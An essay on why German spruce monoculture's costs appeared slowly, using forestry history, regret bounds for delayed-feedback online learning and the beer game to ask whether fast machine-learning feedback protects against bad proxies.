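# Slow Feedback in Forestry and Fast Feedback in Machine Learning

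## What happened in the spruce forests, and why compare them with machine learning?

Scientific forestry is the management of woodland by measurement and calculation, usually to produce a steady harvest of timber. Officials and foresters in Prussia and Saxony developed it between about 1765 and 1800. Over the following century, their successors replaced much of Germany's mixed woodland with conifers, mainly Norway spruce. The first crop grew very well. By the best-known account, the second grew worse on many sites, and by then the people who had planned the change were dead. Writers on technology have since used the story to warn against managing anything by a few convenient numbers, and some apply it to artificial intelligence. But machine-learning systems return results in hours or weeks, while a spruce forest took most of a century, so it isn't obvious that the warning applies to machine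 learning.

### How timber volume became the target

The best-known account is the opening chapter of *Seeing Like a State* (1998) by James C. Scott, a political scientist at Yale. Scott begins with the yearly revenue from timber, which was the main reason early modern rulers valued their forests. Their officials divided a forest into equal plots, one for each year a tree needed to grow, and felled one plot a year. Maps were poor and the big trees were unevenly spread, so the method was a bad basis for a budget. By the late eighteenth century, felling had degraded many of the old stands of oak, beech, hornbeam and linden, so officials also feared a shortage of wood, and states ran competitions for more efficient stoves.

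Foresters responded by counting their trees. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann sent assistants walking side by side through a surveyed plot to mark every tree with a coloured nail, using one colour for each of five sizes of tree. Each assistant started with a known number of nails, so they could count the trees by subtracting the nails left over, and foresters could scale up from the plot to the whole forest. Mathematicians then worked out the saleable wood in a standard tree of each size, starting from the volume of a cone and checking their figures against real trees. This work led to the yield table, which gives the expected height and timber volume of a stand at each age on land of a given quality. A stand is a patch of forest that foresters manage as one unit, usually with trees of one age. With a table and some field checks, a forester could estimate the growth of an entire forest from an office.

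So far, foresters had simplified only their description of the forest. Next, they changed the forest to fit it. They cleared the underbrush, reduced the number of species, often to just one (a monoculture), and planted large tracts at one time in straight rows. Spruce and Scots pine replaced the broadleaf trees that had made up about three quarters of the old forest. Spruce was hardy and grew quickly, and its wood sold well. Joyce and Gardiner note in *The Management of Oak in Germany* that oak grows more slowly than conifers. Scott adds that foresters first thought of spruce as a crop that might restore overcut mixed woods. The profits from the first crop were so large that few of them tried to return to mixed forest.

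Yield tables left out everything that people other than the treasury took from the woods: leaves for fodder and thatch, fruit, twigs for bedding and fencing, bark and roots for medicine, and grazing for animals. They also left out what the trees themselves depended on. Fallen wood and litter build soil, with the help of fungi, insects, birds and mammals, but foresters cleared this material away because it obstructed their work and looked untidy.

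### Rotations, and a cost that took a century

The rotation, the planned time from planting a stand to felling it, has long stayed in the same range for German spruce. By 1874 foresters in the Harz Mountains were setting it at 80 to 120 years, depending on altitude, site and the size of timber that sold best. In Maunder and Mason's *An Interview with Richard P. Plochmann* (1969), Plochmann, who held the chair of forest policy and forest history at Munich, gave the same range for spruce and pine together. Rotations for other trees ran from about 40 years for poplar to as much as 320 for oak grown for veneer, and the national average was around 100.

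Plochmann thought that these periods made foresters conservative, and that they were right to be, since one mistake in a hundred years may ruin the result. David Mason, the American forester interviewing him, said that a washing machine manufacturer can try one design, then another, and switch whenever a better one turns up. "But you can't do that with forestry," he said. Plochmann gave the example of Douglas fir, a North American tree that Germans had been planting for generations. They had needed about a hundred years to find out which regions of North America supplied seed that suited German conditions.

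Scott takes his figures for the damage done by pure spruce from Plochmann's *Forestry in the Federal Republic of Germany* (1968), a 52-page lecture text published by Oregon State University's School of Forestry. In the passage Scott quotes, Plochmann wrote that the harmful effects took "about one century" to show clearly. Many pure stands grew excellently in the first generation but fell back badly in the second. Over two or three generations, the land dropped by one or two site classes, the grades by which foresters rank how well a site grows timber, and production fell by 20 to 30 percent. These figures come from one forester's summary, and Plochmann warned in the same passage that his explanation of the causes was simplified. Measurements on long-term research plots raise doubts about how general the loss was.

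The trouble took a hundred years to appear because, in Scott's explanation, the first spruces lived off fertility that the old mixed forest had built up in the soil. Suppose a stand is planted in 1800 on a 100-year rotation. Foresters fell it in 1900, find the timber plentiful, and replant. They have no evidence that something is wrong with the soil until some years into the twentieth century, when the new trees lag behind the yield table. The feedback delay, meaning the time from a decision to the first observable sign of its effect, is then a little over a century, so nobody who planted the first crop can be alive to measure the second.

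Popular versions of the story tend to obscure this timescale. Scott Alexander's 2017 review of the book, which Grilo's *Book Review* (2024) reposts in part, says the spruces grew stunted "after a generation". That is about right for a generation of trees, but a reader who takes it to mean a generation of people will underestimate the feedback delay by a factor of three or four.

Some of the damage came quickly. In December 1868 storms in parts of the Harz threw down seven times as much spruce as foresters had planned to fell in a year. Heavy snow broke the young, regular stands in particular, and foresters had to watch constantly for bark beetles. Villagers lost their grazing and fodder as soon as conifers replaced the mixed woods, and Scott describes them continuing to graze animals and gather firewood against the rules. Foresters could hardly have missed this, but it didn't count against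 the plan because the plan was for timber. The century's delay therefore applies only to the decline of the soil and of later crops, and slow feedback doesn't explain everything that went wrong in the forests.

In *Excerpt from Seeing Like a State*, Scott objects to planning that shuts out local knowledge, but he says he is not making a blanket case against planning. He thinks the worst disasters also require an authoritarian state and a society too weak to resist. He uses the forest as a parable for this larger argument, of which delay is only a part.

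*The future of the German spruce* (Timber-Online, 2025) reports that spruce still covers 2.3 million hectares of Germany, second only to pine, but that its standing stock fell by 17 percent between 2012 and 2022, to just over a billion cubic metres. It forecasts plentiful supply until 2035 and half the present amount from 2050. The article attributes the changes in German forests to a warming climate, so the decline is not evidence for Plochmann's account of worn-out soils. A spruce felled on schedule today was planted before the middle of the last century, which shows how long a planting decision lasts.

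### Proxies in forests and in models

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people optimize in place of what they want. Proxy failure occurs when the proxy improves or holds steady while what people want gets worse. The state wanted a lasting supply of timber, and timber volume in the present crop was a proxy for it. The foresters' own aim was the greatest possible *constant* volume of wood. According to Plochmann, the proxy was failing late in the first rotation, when the stands were full but the soil was poorer.

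Machine learning depends on proxies from the start. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, often billions of them. During training, a computer changes those numbers in small steps to improve the model's score. During evaluation, developers test the model, preferably on tasks that were not part of the training. Deployment means putting the model to use, for instance in a chatbot or a search engine. If a test goes badly, developers can change the data or the way the model is scored and train it again. This cycle is called the training and evaluation loop. The score rarely measures exactly what developers want. For example, they may want a chatbot to give good advice, but what they have is a large number of ratings showing which answers people liked.

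*Seeing Like a Data Structure*, an essay on Schneier on Security that extends Scott's account to software and AI, gives an example from outside the laboratory. Platforms count comments as a sign that listeners are engaged, so some podcasters mispronounce words on purpose to get people to write in with corrections. This raises measured engagement but, if anything, makes the podcast slightly worse.

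According to the essay, software repeats the simplifications Scott described, and what has changed since his foresters is "their speed and their ubiquity". Speed gives people more chances to notice and correct a mistake, but ubiquity increases the exposure to it. For a forest, that exposure is the area planted before the first sign of trouble, and for an AI system it is the number of people already using it.

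### The argument from speed

Someone who thinks that the forest story has little to teach about AI could argue as follows.

1. The worst costs of growing spruce for timber alone came to light late because rotations were long.
2. Machine-learning models return results within hours to weeks.
3. The faster results come back, the sooner people discover that a proxy is bad.
4. So the spruce forests are a poor guide to AI, where people will find and replace a bad target long before it can do a century of damage.

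This argument is a reconstruction from claims that different people hold. Mason's remark about washing machines comes close to the second and third premises, as applied to manufactured goods. OpenAI has long defended gradual release partly by arguing that developers learn from real use.

Fast feedback has many advantages. If foresters could have grown two crops of spruce in a month, they would have seen within that month that the second grew worse than the first, and it's hard to believe that anyone would have gone on to plant a million hectares. Machine learning developers can find many faults similarly quickly. When a coding model writes programs that don't run, they can find out the same afternoon.

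The third premise needs the most scrutiny because it doesn't specify what the results measure. Foresters had results long before a hundred years had passed. They could measure a stand at twenty, forty and sixty years and compare it with the yield table each time, and in the first rotation those measurements were good. But nobody had an early measurement of the soil's capacity to carry a second crop, and more frequent surveys of timber volume would have produced more good results. Similarly, a developer who runs one test a thousand times in a week learns a lot about what that test measures. Faster results expose a bad proxy only if they are affected by whatever the proxy leaves out.

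The first premise is also weaker than it looks. Long rotations explain why foresters learned late about the soil, but not why officials carried on despite the villagers' losses. Those losses were visible at once, so a shorter rotation would not have helped the villagers.

Another objection is that although the loop is fast, what matters is how long a system's wider effects take to appear. Some effects, which we can call deployment-scale effects, arise only when many people or institutions use a system for a long time. Suppose that schools let pupils draft their essays with a chatbot from the age of ten. The developer may replace the model several times a year and test each version thoroughly, but it will still take eight years to find out whether those pupils can write a clear page unaided at eighteen. More computing power won't shorten that wait. On this view, the second premise holds for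 the model but not for its deployment-scale effects, much as a forester could learn in a season whether seedlings had taken but still had to wait a century for the second crop.

The objection gives a reason to expect that some harms of AI, if they exist, will show up late, but it doesn't establish how large they are or whether there are any. The pupils may turn out to write well. A defender of the argument from speed could also reply that nobody needs to wait the full eight years if tests at eleven or twelve predict what happens at eighteen. Foresters faced the same problem and tried something similar, measuring plots for decades.

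## How slow was the feedback in the forests?

Plochmann's figure of about a century applies to one problem with pure spruce, the drop in timber yield from one crop to the next. Other problems came sooner. A storm can flatten a stand forty years after planting, and the soil changes while the trees are still growing. A forester who noticed an early problem could have acted on it without waiting for the second crop.

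### Storms, snow and insects

Insects were already badly damaging conifers before foresters planted most of the nineteenth century's spruce. *Forest management, ecological continuity and bird protection in 19th century Germany* (Mölder, Schmidt and Meyer, 2017) dates large outbreaks in conifer forests to the late eighteenth century. Around 1800, several German states issued decrees to protect the birds and bats that eat insects.

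Foresters kept arguing about this for most of the century in the *Allgemeine Forst- und Jagdzeitung*, a forestry journal founded in 1825. Mölder and colleagues went through every volume up to 1900 and counted 34 contributions on bird protection in the 1850s alone, 13 of them by the zoologist Constantin Gloger. Gloger wanted foresters to put up nesting boxes and leave old hollow trees standing, since many of these birds and bats live in them. Many foresters adopted the boxes, and a carpenter in Hesse advertised them in the journal from 1864 to 1880. Leaving hollow trees standing was far less popular. An anonymous reviewer wrote in 1865 that no efficient forester would let trees rot for the birds where wood fetched an acceptable price.

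Insect damage was a fast signal and foresters did respond to it, but they preferred the response that let them keep all their timber and left the conifer stands as they were. Some accepted the other remedy very late. Carl Gieseler, a former head forester at Syke in Hanover, recalled in 1894 that he had learned in the 1830s to remove every hollow tree from old oak stands. After watching useful birds decline for decades, he now recommended keeping the trees.

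Wind and snow also damaged stands within the first rotation, as in the Harz in 1868. Researchers at TU Dresden report in *Evaluation of a Restoration Approach After One Century* (2022) that large, even-aged conifer stands gave high yields at first but then suffered increasing storm and insect damage, which drove foresters to look for other methods. One of them, the Munich professor Karl Gayer, argued for mixed forest in the 1880s. The first spruce crop was then just reaching felling age on land planted around 1800, and was half grown on land planted later. This part of the case against pure spruce therefore didn't depend on a second crop.

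Gayer argued for mixed forest about a century before foresters acted on a large scale. According to *quo vadis spruce*, published by Germany's national forest inventory (Bundeswaldinventur), storms in the early 1990s destroyed large areas of spruce, and foresters then began converting pure stands on unsuitable sites to mixed or broadleaf forest with federal and state funding.

### Changes in the soil

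Under spruce, fallen needles tend to build up on the ground instead of mixing into the soil. The topsoil becomes more acidic, and some nutrients become less available to roots. These changes take decades, but they happen within the life of a single crop.

Foresters in the Ore Mountains of Saxony worried about this and began trying a remedy in the 1920s. They planted circular groups of beech in the spruce stands, each 10 to 25 metres across and 40 to 50 metres from the next. They expected beech leaves to restore the soil and beech seedlings to spread into the next crop. The TU Dresden researchers checked the result when the beeches were 88 to 95 years old. They laid a 100-metre line through each of four groups and examined the humus, the layer of decaying plant matter, at 41 points along each line. The humus was thinnest and most biologically active inside the groups, and the effect reached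 about 40 metres from the centre.

This is good evidence that the choice of tree changes the humus within one rotation. The researchers compared different places at one moment rather than one place over time, so their figures don't show how many of those ninety years the change took. Still, well before the first crop was ready to fell, anyone could have dug into the soil to check whether the layer was thickening. It is harder to establish how much a thick humus layer reduces the growth of the next crop.

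Scott's idea that the first spruces lived off the old forest's fertility also does not fit sites where the soil was already poor. *Evaluation of a Restoration Approach After One Century* describes German forests in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries as badly degraded by overcutting, grazing and the removal of litter, and presents the planting of conifers partly as a response to this. Villagers who raked up fallen leaves and needles removed nutrients from the forest. Where people kept raking under the new trees, this may have caused some of the damage that later observers blamed on spruce.

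### Warnings before the second crop

Several foresters objected to the conifers long before anyone could have measured a second crop. August Niemann, writing in Schleswig-Holstein in 1815, opposed turning broadleaf woods into conifer forest because it would alter the "whole natural character" of a region. He thought oaks and beeches should stay as a gift of nature to the homeland. The loss he objected to would be complete the day the oaks came down. He wasn't making a prediction about soil or yields, so no later measurement of timber could have proved him right or wrong.

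Edmund von Berg, who worked first in Hanover and later in Saxony, argued for keeping broadleaf woodland in a long article of 1834 and a book of 1844. Both titles describe conifers driving the broadleaf forests out of northern Germany (spruce in the article, spruce and pine in the book). In 1847 Berg started an inventory of remarkable trees in the Saxon state forests, where a later forester reported the best-known decline in spruce yields.

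Gottlob König came closest to proposing a test. At a meeting of German farmers and foresters at Brünn in 1840, he asked his colleagues to keep the giant stands that survived from earlier times, partly as what we would now call a control group, so that future foresters could compare nature's methods with "our narrow-minded forestry arts". Foresters kept some old trees and a few old stands, but Mölder and colleagues conclude that efficient management removed most of them over the century.

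Niemann and Berg both lectured at forest academies, so many young foresters heard their views. But the spruce was growing very well, and they had little evidence against planting it. Beech was also hard to re-establish after clear-cutting, because its seedlings struggled with frost, compacted soil and browsing deer, while planted conifers did well on the same open ground. Industry wanted more timber every year, and a forester who agreed with Berg still had to explain to his employer why he was growing a slower-growing, more difficult tree.

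From the late 1850s, Max Pressler's soil rent theory also gave the advocates of conifers an economic argument. Building on a formula Martin Faustmann had published in 1849, Pressler held that foresters should choose the species and rotation that gave the best return on land, standing timber and planting costs after interest. By this measure, even-aged conifers on fairly short rotations were the best choice.

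A simplified calculation shows how this rule treats a loss in the second crop. It assumes 3 percent annual interest and a rotation of 100 years, and leaves out planting costs and thinnings. The present value of timber sold after *t* years is its price divided by 1.03 to the power *t*. When the first crop is planted, timber to be felled in year 100 is therefore worth about 1/19 of its sale price, and timber to be felled in year 200 about 1/370. If the second crop yields a quarter less than the first, the present value of the two crops together falls by just over 1 percent. A forester could have believed every warning about the soil, applied the rule correctly, and still planted spruce. Better or earlier evidence of the decline would not have changed that decision much, because losses so far ahead had almost no effect on present value.

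Soil rent theory can't be the whole explanation, though, because it came too late to account for the failure of Niemann's and Berg's objections. In *German Forestry To-day*, a letter from the late 1940s about the forest district he ran between Kassel and Frankfurt, Scherer says that its old broadleaf woods were felled from 1820 onwards and replaced with pine and larch, with spruce following from 1860. Moreover, Prussia managed its forests by a rival theory, forest rent, which aimed for the highest total surplus and ignored interest. Supporters of the two theories argued for decades.

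The soil rent school gained an important position when Gustav Heyer, one of its supporters, became editor of the *Allgemeine Forst- und Jagdzeitung* in 1856. His predecessor, Georg von Wedekind, had been interested in preserving old trees. Reports on such trees appeared regularly until the end of the 1850s and then became rare. Mölder and colleagues link this partly to the change of editor, but also note that fewer remarkable trees were left to report on.

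### The decline in Saxony

The first serious evidence of falling yields came in 1923, when the forester Wiedemann published a study at Tharandt, the seat of Saxony's forest academy. According to its title, the study concerns a decline and stagnation in the growth of spruce at the middle and lower elevations of the Saxon state forests. *Waldwachstum im Wandel* (Pretzsch, 1999), a review of changes in forest growth, cites it as an example of comparing an earlier generation of trees with a later one on the same site. This is the right comparison for Plochmann's claim because it holds the land constant and changes the crop.

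Julian Evans, a British forester who spent decades measuring successive tree crops, summarises the result in *The sustainability of wood production in plantation forestry*, a paper he first gave at the World Forestry Congress in 1997. He writes that significant areas of second- and third-rotation spruce were growing poorly and looked unhealthy. He places them in "lower Saxony", but Wiedemann's title names the Saxon state forests, which lie around Dresden and Chemnitz, not in the north-western region called Lower Saxony. The word "lower" in the title refers to elevation.

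Some of the Saxon spruce that Wiedemann reported on was in its third rotation. With rotations of at least 80 years, a third crop begins at least 160 years after the first. Unless foresters felled the earlier crops early, the first must date from about the 1760s or earlier, when scientific forestry was only beginning. That is well before the usual story, in which planting began after 1800.

Researchers have since blamed the Saxon decline on needle-eating insects, air pollution, monoculture and intensive forestry in general. Evans concludes that much of it came from planting spruce on unsuitable sites. If he is right, repeated cropping was not the main cause, and foresters who had recorded their results site by site might have identified some of those sites during the first crop.

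Scherer, a working forester, made this distinction in his letter. On the dry southern slopes of his district, he wrote, spruce might yield more than pine for one generation, but the soil would deteriorate so far that another generation of pure spruce "would be impossible". On very moist soils he was content to plant nothing but spruce. His claim about the dry slopes was also a prediction rather than a measurement. Foresters had been planting spruce in the district only since 1860, so the oldest of it was less than 90 years old when he wrote, and there was hardly a second crop to judge by. Decades after Wiedemann, Scherer still regarded the failure of the second crop as settled knowledge without having seen one in his own district.

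Later studies gave this belief only limited support. *Evidence of productivity changes*, a review Evans wrote for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), says that investigations after the 1920s "have not confirmed an extensive problem" with spruce in Germany. His earlier paper mentions local declines in Denmark, the Netherlands and the Landes region of France, none large enough to cause alarm, and reports that most second crops in Britain grow as well as the first or better. Serious second-crop losses have occurred elsewhere, in plantations of pine and Chinese fir, so the idea of a decline between crops is sound enough, but it is doubtful how much of Germany's spruce was affected.

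Both reviews are by the same man, so they count as one expert's judgement, and the evidence behind it is thin. According to FAO, foresters rarely keep records from one rotation to the next, change their measurement methods, and lose track of where the plots were. Most comparisons between crops began because people were already worried about yields, so the older literature probably contains too many problem sites. This bias would make Plochmann's figure of a 20 to 30 percent loss a poor estimate for German spruce as a whole, even if it was accurate for the stands studied.

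### Faster growth since 1870

Permanent plots in southwestern Sweden allow a better-documented comparison of two spruce crops. The plots lie within a very uniform area of about 100 hectares that has been forested for hundreds of years, and foresters measured them at short intervals. The data include 22 observation units from the first generation of spruce, which grew mainly between 1880 and 1919, and 17 from the second, which grew mainly between 1950 and 1989. Over its first forty years, the second generation produced 40 percent *more* wood than the first, and its dominant trees were about 20 percent taller at age forty.

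This is the opposite of what we would expect from Plochmann's account, although the plots are in Sweden and the comparison stops at forty years, less than half of a German rotation. The two crops also grew in different conditions. The increase is probably due in part to nitrogen from polluted air, which acts as a fertiliser and has fallen on the region in larger amounts since 1950.

Growth has increased in Central Europe too. *Forest stand growth dynamics in Central Europe have accelerated since 1870* (Pretzsch, Biber and colleagues, 2014) uses some of the oldest forest plots, 36 of spruce and 22 of beech, which foresters have surveyed between 10 and 20 times since the 1870s. In 2000, a 75-year-old spruce stand was adding about 10 percent more volume a year than a stand of the same age had in 1960. The expected volume of a 60-year-old stand rose from 760 to 810 cubic metres of wood per hectare.

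Pretzsch and colleagues attribute the change mainly to higher temperatures and longer growing seasons, and partly to nitrogen and carbon dioxide. Germany warmed by about 1°C in the twentieth century, and at the four weather stations they used, the growing season lengthened by an average of 22 days over 110 years. Nitrogen deposition in Central Europe rose from about 2.5 kilograms per hectare a year in 1900 to more than 9 a century later. They rule out changes in thinning because they chose plots with little or none, and tree breeding because successive stands on many of the plots had the same genetic origin.

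But faster growth doesn't prove that the soil was unharmed. Suppose a century of spruce had cut a site's productivity by 20 percent, while warmth and nitrogen had raised growth by 40 percent. The new crop would grow at 0.8 × 1.4 = 1.12 times the old rate, a gain of 12 percent. A forester would record the same gain if the soil were undamaged and better conditions had added only 12 percent. Plot records of timber volume can't distinguish these cases. A fair test would compare spruce planted in the same year on similar sites, some that had already carried spruce and some that had not, so that both crops had the same weather and polluted air.

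The improvement also made yield tables less reliable as a warning, because most of them described growth under older conditions. Pretzsch and colleagues found that growth rates and standing stocks after 1960 exceeded the range of the standard tables by 50 to 100 percent. A stand on depleted soil could therefore match the table and appear healthy. Pretzsch had cautioned in 1999 that a forest with normal-looking growth may still be impaired, since trees can absorb a good deal of disturbance before their stems grow more slowly. He added that comparing a stand with a yield table can't show why the two differ.

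His review also shows that averages can hide large regional differences. On 27 spruce plots near the Alps, height growth stayed close to the yield table until the 1950s and then climbed to as much as three times the expected rate. In the Bodenmais district of the Bavarian Forest, damaged spruce stands began to decline in the 1970s and fell 10 to 30 percent below the table. Both trends occurred in Bavaria in the same decades, so a forester's view of spruce depended heavily on where he worked.

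Growth does not measure survival, either. Pretzsch and his colleagues left plots hit by storms or bark beetles out of their 2014 study. This was reasonable for measuring how fast intact stands grow, but it excluded the kind of damage that had worried Gayer. Germany's total stock of spruce fell between 2012 and 2022, even though individual stands had been growing faster than in the past. Timber-Online reports that the stock of pine rose by 24 million cubic metres in the same period. *Zuwachsniveau, Zuwachstrend und episodische Zuwachseinbrüche* (Pretzsch, Ammer and colleagues, 2020) describes high growth in normal years and sharp drops in dry years such as 2003 and 2015. It cites earlier work that ranks spruce as losing the most growth in drought, ahead of beech, pine and oak.

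### Which signals were slow

The timeline below marks which of the main costs and warnings depended on a second crop.

| Date | Cost or warning | Did it need a second crop? |
|---|---|---|
| Late 18th century | Large insect outbreaks in conifer forests | No |
| 1815 | Niemann objects to replacing broadleaf woods with conifers | No |
| 1834 and 1844 | Berg argues for keeping broadleaf woodland | No |
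| 1840 | König asks foresters to keep old stands for comparison | No |
| 1868 | Storms throw down spruce in the Harz | No |
| 1880s | Gayer makes the case for mixed forest | No |
| 1920s | Foresters plant beech in Saxon spruce stands to restore the soil | No |
| 1923 | Wiedemann reports poor growth in later crops of Saxon spruce | Yes |
| Early 1990s | Storms destroy large areas of spruce, and publicly funded conversion begins | No |

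Damage from storms, snow and insects appeared within years or decades of planting, and foresters could inspect changes in the humus within a single rotation. Only the fall in yield took a full century to appear. Its size and cause are also the most disputed of these problems, because a comparison between crops grown a hundred years apart includes everything else that changed: the climate, the air, the end of litter raking and the choice of sites. The attribution time, from the first sign of a problem to agreement on its cause, has now run for more than a hundred years for the Saxon spruce, about as long as the wait for the second crop.

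## Why does a long delay make a bad target hard to detect and correct?

Feedback delay and attribution time are separate problems, because better measurement might have given the Saxon foresters evidence sooner without settling the argument over its cause. Exposure is a third problem. The fourth is correction time, which is how long people need to undo or replace a decision once they know what was wrong with it.

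Any one of these can be large while the rest are small. Suppose a forester plants one hectare with a variety that a well-known fungus attacks at age fifty. He waits fifty years for the first sign, but he can identify the fungus in a day and, if he doesn't mind losing the timber, clear and replant the hectare within a season.

In South Australia, it took decades to work out why pine yields had fallen. In the early 1960s, the second crop of radiata pine turned out to yield 30 percent less than the first on average. According to FAO, the main causes were clear only by 1990. Growers had been burning the debris and preparing the ground in ways that lost organic matter, and weeds, especially grasses, had invaded the second crop. Once growers changed these practices and planted better-bred trees, the second and third crops outgrew the first.

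After a storm destroys a stand, by contrast, the cause is obvious the next morning, but a replacement takes decades to grow. Exposure can also be very large even when detection and correction are fast. A company that sends a faulty update to fifty million phones overnight may find the fault and withdraw the update by lunchtime, but the phones will already have received it.

### The arithmetic for a forest

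Foresters in a hypothetical 10,000-hectare forest on a 100-year rotation fell 100 hectares of mixed woodland each year and replant them with spruce. If the spruce has a fault that becomes visible at age 60, they first see it in year 60, after planting 6,000 hectares. If the fault is visible only in the second crop, at age 40, they first see it in year 140, after converting all 10,000 hectares and planting the second crop on 4,000 of them.

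Exposure is the total adoption during the feedback delay. If *a*(*t*) is the area planted in year *t* and *D* is the delay in years, exposure is *a*(1) + *a*(2) + … + *a*(*D*). At a constant rate, this is *a* × *D* until the land runs out. The same sum works for an AI system, with new users in place of hectares.

The planted area can keep growing after the first sign of a fault. Suppose the foresters see the fault in year 60 and need 30 more years to agree that spruce is the cause, about as long as it took in South Australia. If they keep planting until then, they have 9,000 hectares of spruce by year 90. If they then stop planting spruce but let every stand grow to its planned age, they fell the last of it in year 190, so the correction time is 100 years.

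The number of corrections that fit into a period is its length divided by the sum of the feedback delay, the attribution time and the correction time. The foresters take 60 years to see a fault, 30 to trace it and 100 to correct it, a total of 190 years, so they can make about five corrections in a thousand years. A software team that takes one day to see a fault, two to trace it and four to replace the code can make 52 a year. This calculation applies when people try one remedy at a time, and foresters can do better by trying different remedies in different places.

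Faster feedback reduces exposure much more than it shortens the full cycle. If the foresters found a test that revealed the fault at age 10, exposure would drop from 6,000 hectares to 1,000. But the full cycle would shrink only from 190 years to 140, because they would still need the same time to agree on the cause and grow out the old stands. An early sign therefore helps most when foresters are willing to stop planting before they know what is wrong.

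### What a delay costs a learner

Online learning, a branch of machine learning, has a precise theory of how a fixed delay in feedback affects performance. A learner makes one decision in each of *T* rounds, and each decision brings a loss. The learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the single choice that, in hindsight, would have been best to repeat every round. For a forester who picks one species to plant each year, regret is the value lost compared with planting the best single species throughout. When results come back immediately, good methods typically keep regret to about the square root of *T*, so total regret grows but regret per round shrinks towards zero.

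Weinberger and Ordentlich (2002), in *On delayed prediction of individual sequences*, found that the best worst-case strategy for a learner who sees every result *d* rounds late is to divide the rounds among *d* + 1 separate learners. With a delay of two rounds, one learner takes rounds 1, 4, 7 and so on, another takes 2, 5, 8, and the third takes 3, 6, 9. Each sees the result of its last decision before making its next one, so none of them faces a delay. But each learns from only *T*/(*d* + 1) of the *T* rounds.

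Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) show in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* that if a method's regret without delay is at most *f*(*T*), the *d* + 1 copies together have regret of at most (*d* + 1) × *f*(*T*/(*d* + 1)). If *f*(*T*) is *c*√*T* for some constant *c*, the bound is *c*√((*d* + 1)*T*).

Weinberger and Ordentlich's result assumes a constant, known delay and a learner that eventually finds out how every option would have done, including those it didn't choose. Joulani and colleagues relax both assumptions, but their worst-case bound still holds only if the delay doesn't depend on which option is chosen. In forestry the delay does depend on the choice, since some species take far longer to mature than others.

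*Slow Learners are Fast* (Langford, Smola and Zinkevich, 2009) proves a bound of the same form for gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment used to train most models, when each step relies on information *d* rounds old. The bound requires convex (bowl-shaped) losses, suitably shrinking steps and at least *d*² rounds. Regret over *T* rounds is then at most 4*FL*√(*dT*), where *L* limits how steep the losses can be and *F* reflects the size of the region of allowed choices. A forester who decides once a year and waits 60 years for results would need at least 3,600 years for the bound to apply.

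No method can do much better in the worst case. Langford and colleagues show this by giving the learner the same problem *d* times in a row, so that it repeats its mistake *d* times before it can respond. *Multi-Agent Online Optimization with Delays* (2020) uses nearly the same construction to show that this holds even if the learner knows the delay and the number of rounds in advance. To bring regret per round down to a given level, a learner therefore needs *d* + 1 times as many rounds as it would without a delay. A learner that needs 100 rounds without a delay needs 6,100 with a delay of 60 rounds.

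The worst case allows losses to change in any way. Joulani and colleagues also studied a steadier case, where each round's outcome is drawn independently from one fixed distribution. In that case, a delay adds to regret instead of multiplying it, and the amount added depends on the largest number of decisions awaiting results at once. In the forest example, the foresters would plant without any results for sixty years, then receive one year's results every year. The delay would add regret roughly equal to the exposure, and only once.

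These bounds also require the delay to stay within limits. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, describe a forecaster who predicts one coin toss once before seeing the result, a second toss ten times, a third a hundred times, and so on. The best possible forecast is always 50 percent. But each new toss counts for more than all the earlier ones combined, so if one gambler always bets on heads and another always bets on tails, whichever is right about the latest toss pulls ahead. No forecaster can get regret per round down to zero against both. Garrabrant and colleagues construct a method that eventually predicts as well as possible if it can consult an expert who already does, but they can guarantee very little about how long it takes.

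Delays in a forest don't grow forever, but the first spruce crop was similar to the repeated coin. By the 1880s foresters could point to a great many thriving stands, most of them on land that had never carried planted spruce before. Those stands were closer to a single coin that nobody had yet looked at than to thousands of separate results on whether the soil would support a second crop.

The most important assumption for a bad target is that the loss the learner receives is the loss people care about. A forester can have low regret in timber volume while the soil gets worse. More feedback also does not remove some errors in turning forecasts into plans. *IGT-OMD* (Amoh, Parker and Marrero, 2026) studies learners whose forecasts feed a second calculation that chooses the action. If that calculation is always slightly off, it can add loss in every round, so the total keeps growing in proportion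 to the number of rounds, *T*.

### How forestry broke the conditions

Delay slows learning but doesn't prevent it, as long as the results arrive, people can match them to the right decisions, and conditions stay much the same in between. In forestry, often none of these requirements was met.

Where foresters kept no records from one rotation to the next, they never learned many of the results. FAO notes that long-term monitoring is often a low priority for research funding and that small changes in growth are hard to detect. The results foresters did learn were often hard to match to a decision. In Joulani and colleagues' model, every result has a time stamp that identifies the decision behind it, but a forester who can't find the old plot has no equivalent. Results are also hard to compare when measuring conventions change. If one generation counts the wood in the branches and the next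 counts only the trunk, the second crop will look smaller even if the trees are identical.

Growing conditions also changed as villagers stopped raking litter, more nitrogen settled from the air, and the climate warmed. In Britain, researchers predicting productivity from site conditions often had to include the planting date as well. Sitka spruce produced an extra cubic metre of wood per hectare a year for each decade later it was planted, and Japanese larch an extra 1.6. Breeding and better methods may account for some of this increase. Changing conditions also make regret a weaker standard, because it compares a forester's results with those of the best single species for the whole period, and a species that suited 1800 may be a poor choice for 2000.

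Evans came much closer to meeting the conditions in Swaziland, where growers fell pine for pulp after only 15 to 17 years. This short rotation let him measure three successive crops within his career, over 32 years, with the second and third on exactly the same plots. On the granite soils that cover most of the forest, the third crop had 11 percent more volume per hectare than the second at age 13 or 14, a difference just short of statistical significance. On a small area of phosphate-poor soil, the second crop had grown worse than the first, but the decline did not continue into the third. But some of the third crop probably came from better stock, and it had grown through a severe drought, so the comparison still mixes several causes.

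### How people manage delayed systems

Even when results arrive, people tend to use them badly. The best-known evidence comes from *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987), which appeared in *Management Science* in 1989. Sterman, a management researcher at MIT, used a board game called the beer game. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each orders beer from the next one up the chain and waits several weeks for it. Every case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and every case owed to a customer costs a dollar. Customers buy four cases a week until week 5 and eight a week from then on. Only the retailer sees what customers order, and the players aren't supposed to talk.

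Sterman collected 48 games over four years and kept the 11 with reliable records, which had 44 players ranging from undergraduates to senior executives. On average, a team's costs were ten times those of a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings and no extra information. Players ran out of beer, ordered more and more, and then had far too much when it all arrived. Customers were ordering four more cases a week than before, but the factories' orders reached an average peak of 32. The sample probably makes the players look slightly better than they were, because the games with the highest costs also tended to have the most bookkeeping errors.

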